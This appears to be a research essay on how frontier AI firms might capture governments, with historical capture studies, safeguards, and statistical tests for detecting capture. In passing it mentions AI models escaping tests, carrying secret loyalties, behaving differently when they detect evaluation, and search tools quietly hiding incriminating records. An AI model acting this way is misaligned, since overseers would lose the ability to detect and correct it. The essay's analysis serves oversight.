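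**Coordination depends partly on Washington.** The leading firms are American, so the EU has to deal with a foreign host state that may defend them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission could still fine an AI firm, but it would have to consider how the United States might retaliate against European companies.

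**Obedience is mostly untested.** OpenAI and Anthropic answered the requests, which is much easier than withdrawing a model. They may also have a legal defense. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the European market, and a court may have to decide.

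The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it planned to seek testimony from top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that seems more interested in keeping American industry ahead than in regulating it. The inquiry could therefore slow down if the president wanted to protect the companies.

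State officials don't answer to the president. The day before news of the subpoenas broke, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. New York has gone further with the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so its penalties are untested.

This activity is evidence that AI firms don't control these governments today. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is further evidence, since the government excluded a leading firm from military work. But most of the investigations followed embarrassing accidents that companies or their victims had made public. They show that officials will pursue firms over visible failures, but not that officials would notice and resist quiet steering. The model also gives a reason to wait and see how the firms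 respond. If they react to the new powers by gaining more influence over the people who use those powers, enforcement could fade without any change in the law.

### Safeguards for each condition

Many proposals for governing AI would help with only one of the four conditions:

| Condition | Safeguards | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know | Protected ways for insiders to report wrongdoing, and independent checks of companies' claims | Insiders who are loyal or afraid, or whose jobs AI has taken over |
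| They can act without the firm | Several suppliers, and expert staff and AI tools for legislatures and courts | A goal that all the suppliers share |
| They can coordinate | Separate bodies with overlapping powers, and secure communications | Retaliation by the firm's home government |
| People and machines obey | Human enforcement staff, and AI trained to follow the law | Disobedience that tests don't detect |

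The EU has opened a confidential reporting channel for technology workers. Forethought wants staff at American national security agencies to have a similar way to take concerns to Congress. Insider reports would be especially useful in cases of secret loyalty, which audits might miss.

Forethought also suggests training legislators and judges to use AI, bringing technical experts into their offices and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. These measures would help the legislature and courts question a ministry that relied too heavily on one firm, but they would help less if the legislature and courts bought their own AI systems from that firm.

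Overlapping powers make it harder for a firm to stop every investigation. If the FTC dropped its inquiry, the state attorneys general could continue their lawsuit. But a company could also face contradictory orders from different authorities, which is one reason firms give for wanting a single national law. Private communication tools would let officials organize against a firm, but would also help people conspire with it.

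Law-following AI is the most ambitious of these safeguards. Developers would train government systems to obey the law even when the person giving instructions wanted something else. An AI tax system trained this way would investigate its own developer if the law required it. But someone has to decide which laws the system must follow and how it should handle unclear ones. Two federal courts disagreed about the government's measures against Anthropic, so an AI system could hardly have determined with certainty which orders were lawful. The government would also need a way to test whether the training had worked, preferably without relying on the developer.

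Until such tests exist, human enforcement staff are the simplest protection for the fourth condition. A government could automate most of its tax collection and still keep enough human inspectors to investigate its largest AI supplier. This would cost money, and Forethought acknowledges that safeguards can slow AI adoption and leave a country weaker against foreign competitors. But the government would need these inspectors only for the few cases in which the supplier has a reason to want an investigation to fail.

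## Which political regimes are most vulnerable

How well a government can resist an AI firm depends heavily on whether it is a host state, with legal power over the firm's data centers and executives, or a client state that only buys its services. A client state can cancel the contract, block the product or fine a local subsidiary, but it can't compel the firm's engineers in California to act.

Client states are easier to capture, but the firm usually gains less from capturing them. Control of a small country's ministries might bring some contracts, while control of the US government would let the firm influence its own merger cases, safety rules and export licenses. One exception is the European Union, where tax measures generally need every member's consent, so a firm with a hold over one small member could block an EU-wide tax on AI.

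Some countries fall in between. The United Arab Emirates hosts a large data center project for OpenAI and its partners. The government could seize the buildings, but it would need American export licenses to replace the chips, and the people who develop the models work elsewhere.

A client state may also have to contend with the firm's home government. In the 1930s Guatemala's dictator, Jorge Ubico, gave the United Fruit Company generous land and tax concessions. After a revolution, President Jacobo Árbenz expropriated much of the company's unused land, and in 1954 the CIA organized the coup that removed him. Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying mattered compared with the US government's fear of communism.

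Even canceling a contract takes administrative capacity. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, Kim Phuc Tran (2026) points out that a state can keep legal jurisdiction over a service and still have no practical way to change its supplier. Regulators may also have strong powers but too few qualified people to use them. National indicators mostly measure resources and activity, so they don't show which countries could leave a supplier.

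### Capture was worst halfway through reform

The best-known comparison of countries comes from the 1999 survey behind the original definition of state capture. *Capture al Estado, capture al día* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann 2001), the Spanish edition of a World Bank paper, uses interviews with managers or owners of more than 3,600 firms in 22 post-communist countries.

In the survey, firms reported whether six practices had significantly affected their business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal court rulings, and commercial court rulings; the misuse of central bank funds; and illicit payments to political parties. A country's capture index is the share of firms that answered yes, averaged over the six practices. The index averaged 20% across countries and ranged from 6% to 41%.

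| Country | Lack of civil liberties (1 = freest, 7 = least free) | Capture index |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2.0 | 7% |
| Latvia | 2.0 | 30% |
| Armenia | 4.0 | 7% |
| Ukraine | 4.0 | 32% |
| Azerbaijan | 4.3 | 41% |
| Belarus | 6.0 | 8% |
| Uzbekistan | 6.0 | 6% |

Capture was generally worst in countries that had privatized and held elections but still had weak legal institutions and concentrated political power. A straight line relating capture to civil liberties explains only 1% of the variation between countries. A curve explains 47%:

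capture = constant + 0.336 × *x* − 0.044 × *x*²

Here *x* is the civil liberties score, and the curve peaks at 0.336 ÷ (2 × 0.044), or about 3.8, near the middle of the scale. In the freest countries, public scrutiny made it risky for politicians to sell laws. Belarus and Uzbekistan had few private firms strong enough to buy laws. In the countries in between, the Communist Party had lost control of the state, and nothing else yet restrained the firms. But with only 22 countries the curve is rough, and Latvia and Armenia are far from it.

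Partial reform could also last. According to Hellman and Kaufmann, firms that bought laws in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms there, while the business sector as a whole grew less than half as fast as in low-capture countries. The firms that benefited used their influence to block further reform. An AI supplier might similarly benefit if a government automated its ministries but put off hiring anyone to audit the systems.

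The survey is a poor guide to how well a country could resist an AI firm. It measured illicit payments, so it would miss influence through advice or dependence. And, as Hellman and colleagues acknowledge, one powerful monopolist could capture more of a state than many smaller firms competing to bribe it. Belarus scored low partly because it had no strong private companies of its own, but their absence wouldn't protect it from a foreign one.

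Rich democracies aren't necessarily safe from capture either. Hellman and Kaufmann report that in a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries, the Scandinavian countries had little capture, in sharp contrast to the United States. Many rich countries had little everyday bribery but a lot of capture, including forms that were close to legal.

### Officials, parties and journalists

Hiring civil servants on merit seems to make a state harder to capture. In *The Merit of Meritocratization* (2012), Carl Dahlström, Victor Lapuente and Jan Teorell compared 52 countries and found less corruption where governments recruited officials for their skills instead of their political connections. High pay and secure careers made no clear difference. An official who doesn't owe her job to the minister can more safely tell him that the firm's forecast is wrong. But the study measured only corruption, and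 merit hiring did not stop American regulators from sharing the banks' outlook before 2008.

Party competition can protect a state even if no politician is especially honest. Grzymala-Busse's *Introduction* (2012) to her book *Rebuilding Leviathan*, which covers nine post-communist countries, argues that governments take less from the state when an opposition might replace them. Because they fear losing power, they behave better and set up watchdogs that will also restrain their successors.

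*Re-stating Party Development in Central and Eastern Europe* (2008), a reply to a reviewer, explains that party competition restrains a government only if voters can tell the parties apart and the opposition exposes misconduct and could plausibly govern. In Slovenia the same parties stayed in office for years, but constant criticism in parliament set off six crises among them. In the Czech Republic, a 1998 pact between the two largest parties dampened their criticism of each other, and every other party refused to govern with the Communists.

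Her theory concerns parties that exploit the state for themselves. A firm could weaken this protection by making itself useful to both sides, as the Southern Pacific did in California. The opposition would then keep quiet about the scandal involving the firm while still exposing all the others.

The cost of politics also matters. In Britain's 2024 election, a party contesting every seat in Great Britain could legally spend about £34 million (roughly $45 million) on its national campaign. Leading the Future, the network that opposed strict AI regulation, spent more than that on the 2026 American midterms. Spending caps make it harder to buy an election outright, but they also let a fairly small donation make up a large part of a party's budget. Grzymała-Busse thinks state funding of parties matters less than whether the rules are transparent, are enforced, and keep new parties out.

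Peru provides unusually direct evidence about the press because its intelligence chief in the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records of his bribes to judges, politicians and television owners. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) finds that he paid television owners about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. He evidently considered television the greatest threat. In September 2000, a small cable channel he hadn't bribed showed a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government collapsed within months.

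The number of suppliers affects how much a firm needs to pay for influence. In the 1999 survey, firms whose customers would keep buying after a large price increase had more influence over laws but were not significantly more likely to bribe officials to shape them. An AI firm without close competitors could have the same advantage. A second supplier would weaken that advantage on most issues.

### Hungary before and after Orbán

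Hungary had one of the lowest capture scores in 1999. Fazekas and Tóth, in *From corruption to state capture*, later examined more than 53,000 Hungarian public contracts from 2009 to 2012, worth over €11 billion. They gave each contract a risk score based on warning signs such as short bidding periods. When a buyer allowed five days or fewer for bids, the probability that only one company would bid was 21.2% higher than when it allowed more than 20 days.

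They then looked at which public bodies and companies repeatedly signed high-risk contracts with each other. By their measure, about 60% of organizations were partly or fully captured. That share hardly changed after Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a landslide in 2010, but local clusters of risky contracts became less distinct, and captured organizations moved closer to the center of the contracting network.

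The 1999 index and this one measure different things, so comparing them can't show that capture increased. The contracts also don't show whether businesses had captured the state or politicians had captured the businesses. Fazekas and Tóth leave that question open, and they don't claim that the change of government caused the change in the network. In *From Free Market Corruption Risk to the Certainty of a State-Run Criminal Organization* (2019), the sociologist Bálint Magyar distinguishes capture by oligarchs from a "mafia state", which the governing politicians run as a criminal organization. If power is that concentrated, a firm may end up working for the ruler.

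In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Fidesz after 16 years, even though Orbán's allies controlled much of the media. Pressure from the EU, which had been withholding billions in funding, helped. The new government set up an office to recover public assets, and by October police had arrested a former central bank governor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (2026). Undoing the damage will be slow. The head of the new office called it naive to expect final verdicts in the big corruption cases within her six-year term, according to Ziarul de Gardă's *Ungaria începe să vâneze miliardele sistemului Orbán*.

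### Democracies, autocracies and federations

In a democracy, a firm can try to influence legislators, party leaders, regulators, judges and voters, but many of them can also resist it. Whether having so many people involved helps the firm depends on what it wants.

Suppose three bodies must approve a new law, and the firm has an independent 60% chance of winning over each. To pass the law, it needs all three, so its chance is 0.6³, or about 22%. To block the law, it needs only one, so its chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. With a single ruler, the chance would be 60% either way. Democracies with many checks should therefore be vulnerable to a firm that wants to avoid regulation, but much harder to capture for one that needs the government to do something new.

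In an autocracy, a firm may need to capture only one person, but that person can also destroy the firm. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled the Chinese payments company Ant Group, publicly criticized the country's financial regulators. Within two weeks, regulators summoned him and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale of about $37 billion, two days before trading was due to start. The authorities made Ant restructure, and Ma gave up control in 2023.

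The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Ant's investors included people with ties to powerful Chinese families, but those political connections didn't save the company. Its popularity didn't save it either, because the government could punish the owners while leaving the payments service running. A host state could try the same with an AI firm, if the staff kept working and nobody had secretly made the models loyal to the owners.

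A firm that relies on an autocrat may lose its protection when he loses power, as United Fruit did in Guatemala when the dictator Jorge Ubico fell in 1944. Democracies change leaders more often, but a firm with allies in every party may keep its influence through those changes.

An AI firm can capture individual states within a federation. When Amazon sought a site for a second headquarters in 2017, it received 238 bids from cities and regions. AI firms choosing sites for data centers can likewise make states compete with one another. But Amazon dropped its plan for New York in 2019 after local politicians and residents objected, so a region can resist an offer that others would accept. If a firm captures one state, the national government and other states can still act, unless a national law takes away the other states' power to regulate.

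### Is an AI firm bigger than a government?

The leading AI firms take in more money than many governments spend. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A Reuters source put Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of July above $65 billion.

| Country | Approximate government spending, 2025 | OpenAI's reported revenue compared with it |
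|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | $5 billion | 14 times as large |
| Singapore | $95 billion | About three quarters |
| United Kingdom | $1.8 trillion | 4% |
| United States | $7 trillion | 1% |

These figures measure different things. Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, and most of that money goes to chips, electricity and staff. A firm with $70 billion in revenue and $75 billion in costs has no money left for influence unless investors provide it. Governments have also committed most of their budgets in advance, to expenses such as pensions and salaries, but they can raise taxes and back their demands with force. Singh and Reuel note that some technology companies' valuations exceed the GDP of many small countries. That comparison is even less useful because a valuation reflects expected profits over many years, while GDP measures one year's output.

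A more informative comparison would be between what a firm could spend in a country and what politics costs there, or between the firm's technical staff and the ministry's. Wealth does bring access. Mint reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sat alongside presidents and prime ministers at the 2026 G7 summit.

### Two national agreements

Britain and Rwanda have both signed agreements with frontier AI firms. In July 2025 the British government and OpenAI signed a legally non-binding memorandum on using AI in public services and investing in infrastructure. Britain had signed a similar one with Anthropic that February. Britain has a large professional civil service, a competitive press and its own institute for testing AI models. The OpenAI memorandum gives the company access to officials, but so far little power over them.

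Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic in February 2026 covering health, education and the use of Claude by government software developers. Rwanda appears to have several of the risk factors. Its budget is small, and President Paul Kagame won 99% of the vote in 2024, so there is little opposition to question a deal. A supplier could become hard to replace in a health ministry with few engineers.

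A more realistic concern than Anthropic ruling Rwanda is that officials would find it hard to refuse a later request, such as for access to health data, once clinics relied on the system. Kagame's government has long experience with foreign donors who pay for services it needs, and it could end the agreement if it accepted the disruption. Nothing in the agreement suggests that Anthropic wants political control.

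Singh and Reuel think technology companies could deter strict regulation by threatening to leave Singapore, where the industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024. But Singapore has a strong civil service and many technology companies, so it could probably resist such a threat from a single company.

### The intelligence curse

A government that is hard to capture today could become easier to capture if AI changed where its money came from. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine share Hadshar's worry that AI will take away workers' leverage, and argue that governments would then have less reason to invest in schools, health and freedom. They compare this to the resource curse, the theory that states funded by oil neglect or repress their people.

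Suppose a government raises $60 billion a year from one AI firm and $40 billion from everyone else. A tax revolt that halved what everyone else paid would cost the government $20 billion, while losing the firm would cost it $60 billion. Officials would therefore have more to fear from upsetting the firm than the public. The government might still hold the stronger position, because the firm couldn't easily move its data centers.

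Evidence for the resource curse is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross offered a way to reconcile these results in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), arguing that oil began to obstruct democracy only around 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries and started collecting the profits that foreign companies used to keep.

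If AI follows the same pattern, the curse should mainly affect states that collect a large share of AI profits, which would usually be host states. In client states, by contrast, citizens could lose jobs and pay less tax while the profits went abroad, leaving the government with less money to build an alternative to the foreign supplier.

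## How capture could be recognized

Two governments might both decide against taxing data centers. In one, officials studied the tax and concluded that it would drive investment abroad. In the other, an AI firm supplied the forecast and nobody could check it. An observer couldn't tell from the policy alone which government the firm had captured. Open disputes between firms and officials would be better evidence, but a firm in full control would have few of them, partly because of non-decisions, in which issues that threaten the firm are kept off the agenda.

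The post-communist capture index and the Geithner study wouldn't help much either, since one measured illicit payments and the other investors' expectations.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set three requirements for a claim of capture:

1. An account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
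3. Action by the industry that aimed at the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive, or that it gained, isn't enough to prove capture. Large American textile companies, for example, stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they had come to like the rule because it kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support could also explain why the rule survived. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* adds that decisions matching an industry's wishes may reflect ordinary representation, or interests that happen to coincide.

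A candid document can also mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to take the railroads' view more and more as it aged. His letter shows only that he predicted capture, though scholars have often cited it as proof that the railroads captured the commission. In 1910 the same commission ruled against the Southern Pacific over its charge for freight cars.

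Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting all three requirements is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business until Congress abolished it. Even in that case, they think it is hard to prove that the airlines caused the board's decisions.

Each requirement would be difficult to apply to an AI firm. Carpenter suggests in an essay for ProMarket that researchers could use the statutes Congress has passed to define the public interest, and ask whether an industry has pushed an agency away from them. That works for a captured agency but not for a captured legislature, because the firm would have influenced the statutes too. Opinion polls are another possible benchmark. Gallup found that 80% of Americans want AI safety rules even if these slow development, according to ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), a commentary from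 a free-market think tank. But a firm might change public opinion as well. A safer benchmark is a law or an election promise from before the government began to rely on the firm, although it will become less useful as circumstances change.

The second requirement, a shift in policy, is hard to show because few rules apply specifically to AI. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens regulation instead of acquiring rules that protect it. If an AI firm prevents regulation from starting, there may be no shift to observe. A researcher would have to estimate what the government would otherwise have done, perhaps from similar governments that don't use the firm's systems.

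Coglianese writes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values and their assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Investigators should therefore publish their benchmark before they examine the government's decisions.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are currently more common. That is reasonable for scholars deciding what to publish, but a government deciding whether to protect itself can act on weaker evidence. For example, if a second supplier costs $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss from capture, it is worth paying for once the chance of capture exceeds 5%.

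### Why counting wins proves little

In an invented example, a firm that has captured a government wins 80% of its disputes with officials, while a merely persuasive firm wins 60%. The capturing firm would win exactly eight disputes out of ten about 30% of the time, and the persuasive firm about 12% of the time, so that result is about 2.5 times as likely under capture.

An observer who gave capture a 5% chance beforehand put the odds at 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 2.5 gives 2.5 to 19, or about 12%. Each win multiplies the odds by only 4/3 and each loss halves them, so even 32 wins in 40 independent disputes would raise the probability to 67%.

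Firms also choose their disputes. A persuasive firm that fought only when it expected to win might win 80% of the time too, and its record would not be evidence of capture.

Evidence of capture is more useful if a firm that only persuades officials would rarely produce it. Suppose a minister has publicly promised outside audits of AI models, the firm objects, and she drops the audits without giving a new reason. If such a reversal occurs each year in 30% of captured governments and 3% of others, seeing one favors capture by 10 to 1 and would raise its probability from 5% to about 34%. A year without a reversal is only weak evidence against capture, since it would lower the probability from 5% to about 4%.

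It can also be a sign of capture when officials change their position soon after the firm does. A leading firm might support licenses for AI developers, then oppose them when a license would delay its own next model. A ministry that supported licenses on their merits should keep supporting them. If it changes its position a few weeks after the firm does, shared beliefs are a poor explanation for their agreement, unless new facts persuaded both.

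A failed attempt to leave the firm may be the clearest sign of capture. If a ministry announces that it will change suppliers, spends a year trying, and then renews the old contract on worse terms, it has shown that it can't easily refuse the firm, though not that the firm uses this power to change policy.

### Whose preferences does American policy follow?

The best-known attempt to measure who influences the American government compares policy with opinion polls. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey questions on 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002. He estimated how many people at different income levels supported each policy and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) uses these data to argue that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens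 had little or no independent influence. It uses people at the 90th income percentile to represent the elites.

One problem is that these people usually agreed with everyone else. Majorities of the rich and the middle wanted the same thing on 1,594 of the policies, or 89.6%, according to Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* On those policies, both groups would get their way or lose together, whichever one the government listened to. That left 185 disagreements:

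| | Government adopted the policy | Government didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rich in favor, middle opposed | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favor, rich opposed | 20 | 58 |

The rich won 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be chance. But the government adopted 37% of the policies that only the rich wanted and 26% of those that only the middle wanted. More than half of the wins for the rich came from blocking a policy. Some of their wins didn't fit the stereotype. For example, the rich favored wider access to the abortion pill RU-486 and got it, although the middle opposed it.

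Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that the policies most popular with middle-income people were usually also the most popular with the affluent. Even where the two groups differed in their level of support, policy therefore ended up about where it would have been if officials had followed the middle and ignored the affluent.

A newer dispute concerns the method. To separate the groups, Gilens had looked at policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears when researchers combine the parts. An invented example with four equally common kinds of policy shows how this can happen:

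| | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent keener | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Affluent keener | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Poor keener | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor keener | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each pair of rows, the chance of adoption is 10 points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher. But across all four rows, the average chance is 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favor, so the poor seem to have no influence.

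The same example also fits a government that ignores the poor. In every row, the chance of adoption equals 5% plus half the support among the affluent, so that support alone predicts the result. Enns accepts that Gilens's real data can't show which income groups officials respond to, but he finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups.

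Enns also points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The opinions of such families are a poor guide to those of billionaires. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed, since policies were still more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than others did. Enns replied that officials couldn't know about such gaps between groups, so something else must explain the pattern.

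A study of AI firms would face the same difficulty if the firms and officials agreed on most questions. It should concentrate on cases where their stated positions differ and treat the rest as uninformative. It should also measure the positions of particular firms rather than those of "business" in general. It would still miss proposals that nobody raised, just as Gilens's data omit policies that pollsters never asked about.

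### Five tests for an AI firm

A government could also test its relationship with a supplier directly.

| Test | Data needed | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agency replace the supplier within six months? | A timed trial of another system, with error rates before and after | The agency's old software causes the delay, and the supplier never asks for any policy | The agency can switch, but only to a firm that wants the same policies |
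| Do recommendations change when it uses a rival model? | The same files run through both models, sorted by whether the firm has a stake | The rival is worse at the work, or has its own bias | Both models favor the AI industry |
| Who drafts the rules and who negotiates? | Early drafts, editing histories and meeting records | Officials copied the firm's wording because it was accurate | The firm made its requests by phone, or officials guessed them |
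| Which investigations stop? | A register of cases opened and closed, with reasons | The evidence ran out | The agency never opened a case, or kept it open and did nothing |
| Do officials learn of incidents from the firm or on their own? | The date and source of the first report of each incident | An honest firm reports sooner than anyone else could | Officials detect only the incidents that are hard to hide |

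The replacement test requires a practical trial as well as a written exit plan. The benefits agency in the earlier example could process one region's claims on another system for a month and count the late and mistaken payments. The test's time limit should be shorter than a minister's expected term. Oberman defines a person's power as the best result she can guarantee whatever her adviser says. By that definition, an agency that couldn't manage without its supplier has lost power even if the supplier has always behaved well.

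Comparing models works best if officials separate the files in which the firm has a stake from those in which it has none. Suppose two models disagree on 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Officials should look for the cause of the 20-point difference, but either model could be responsible. They could ask experts to review the disputed files without telling them which model made which recommendation. They should mix the comparison into ordinary work, in case a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and repeat it regularly, because a single check at launch can miss later changes.

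An agency that often cites an AI firm in its drafting records may not be following the firm's wishes. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules by Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups and then rejected their requests, perhaps to make the rule easier to defend in court. Similar wording in the firm's and a ministry's documents is also weak evidence of capture if the whole ministry writes with the firm's assistant. Investigators should look for clauses that benefit the firm and trace who first proposed them. They could also check whom the other side approaches first in negotiations, since China's diplomats in Kastner's story went to the chief executive before the president.

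To tell whether an agency favors a firm in its investigations, a researcher needs to compare them with similar cases. If the agency normally closes 40% of such cases without action, the chance that it would close all five cases against one firm is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A researcher who examined 100 companies with five cases each would expect to find about one such record by luck, so the record is stronger evidence if the researcher named the firm beforehand.

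Officials can use incident reports to estimate how many incidents they don't know about, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the firm reports 20 incidents in a year. Independently of the firm, insiders and outside researchers find ten, of which the firm had reported four, or 40%. If that share is typical, the firm's 20 reports cover 40% of all incidents, so there were about 50, and officials never heard of about 24 of them. The true number would be higher if the firm and the others tended to notice the same conspicuous accidents. The European Commission, which learned of some AI incidents from the press, could make such an estimate if it recorded the source of every report.

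A bad result on one test shouldn't count as capture. A firm that is hard to replace may be good at its job, and a model's bias may be accidental. The case becomes much stronger if the agency can't stop using the firm, the model's advice favors the firm on files that affect its interests, and investigations of the firm keep stopping. Even then, the tests don't establish intent, which Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture. In South Africa, evidence of intent came from leaked emails and a judicial inquiry that could compel testimony.

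### When the state controls the firm

Investigators could also make the reverse error of seeing capture where the state controls its firms. Like a captured state, such a state might give firms generous contracts, let their executives advise ministers, regulate them lightly and seldom investigate them.

ECAEF argues that state control of AI companies is becoming normal. In its view, governments leave them alone until the technology affects military power or national security, and then take charge. China does this partly by law, for instance by requiring major firms to have Communist Party committees. ECAEF thinks Western governments are reaching a similar result through contracts and security designations. Its main evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI's decision soon afterward to accept use of its models for any lawful purpose.

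That evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the Pentagon could set the terms on which it bought AI. ECAEF published its commentary before the main court rulings, which were split. One confrontation also can't show that governments control AI firms in general.

Investigators can tell the two arrangements apart by asking which side gives way when the government and the firm want different things, and how much it loses by doing so. Suppose a government bans AI sales to a foreign country, and a firm obeys and loses $5 billion in revenue. A year later the government gives it a $1 billion contract. The firm has lost far more than it gained, and by the government's choice, though an observer who saw only the contract might suspect capture. If the firm had instead resisted and the government had dropped the ban against its own stated aims, suspecting capture would be reasonable.

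The order of events can mislead. A firm that expects a ban may leave the country first, which can make the government seem to be following the firm's lead. Private messages from both sides could show whether the firm expected the ban or ordered it.

A firm may also control some areas of policy but not others. A government might decide how its army uses AI while the firm writes the safety rules. A single verdict on the whole state would hide this, so investigators should run the tests separately for each area.

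### Records on the firm's own systems

Most of these tests need emails, drafts and logs. If a ministry uses the firm's cloud and AI assistant, those records may be stored on the firm's computers. Someone at the firm could delete an incriminating draft. A search tool that left the draft out of its results would be harder to detect than a deletion, because the file would still be there for anyone who knew to ask for it.

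An independent archive could reduce this risk by copying the records every day and publishing a short code computed from each day's files. If anyone changed a file later, the files would no longer match the code. But the code can't reveal a record that never reached the archive, and a phone call may leave no record at all. Investigators would then need witnesses or notes kept by other participants, such as competitors or foreign diplomats.

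Recognizing capture would also require someone independent to judge the evidence. Carpenter thinks courts are poorly suited to measuring capture. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, have the right investigative powers, but he worries that they are too busy. Universities increasingly depend on money from companies and the government. He also complains that nobody has agreed on the warning signs, and suggests that a president could set criteria by executive order. But a president whom the firm had already captured could choose criteria that the firm would pass. It would be better for the legislature or an independent auditor to set the criteria and start the archive before the ministry adopts the firm's systems.
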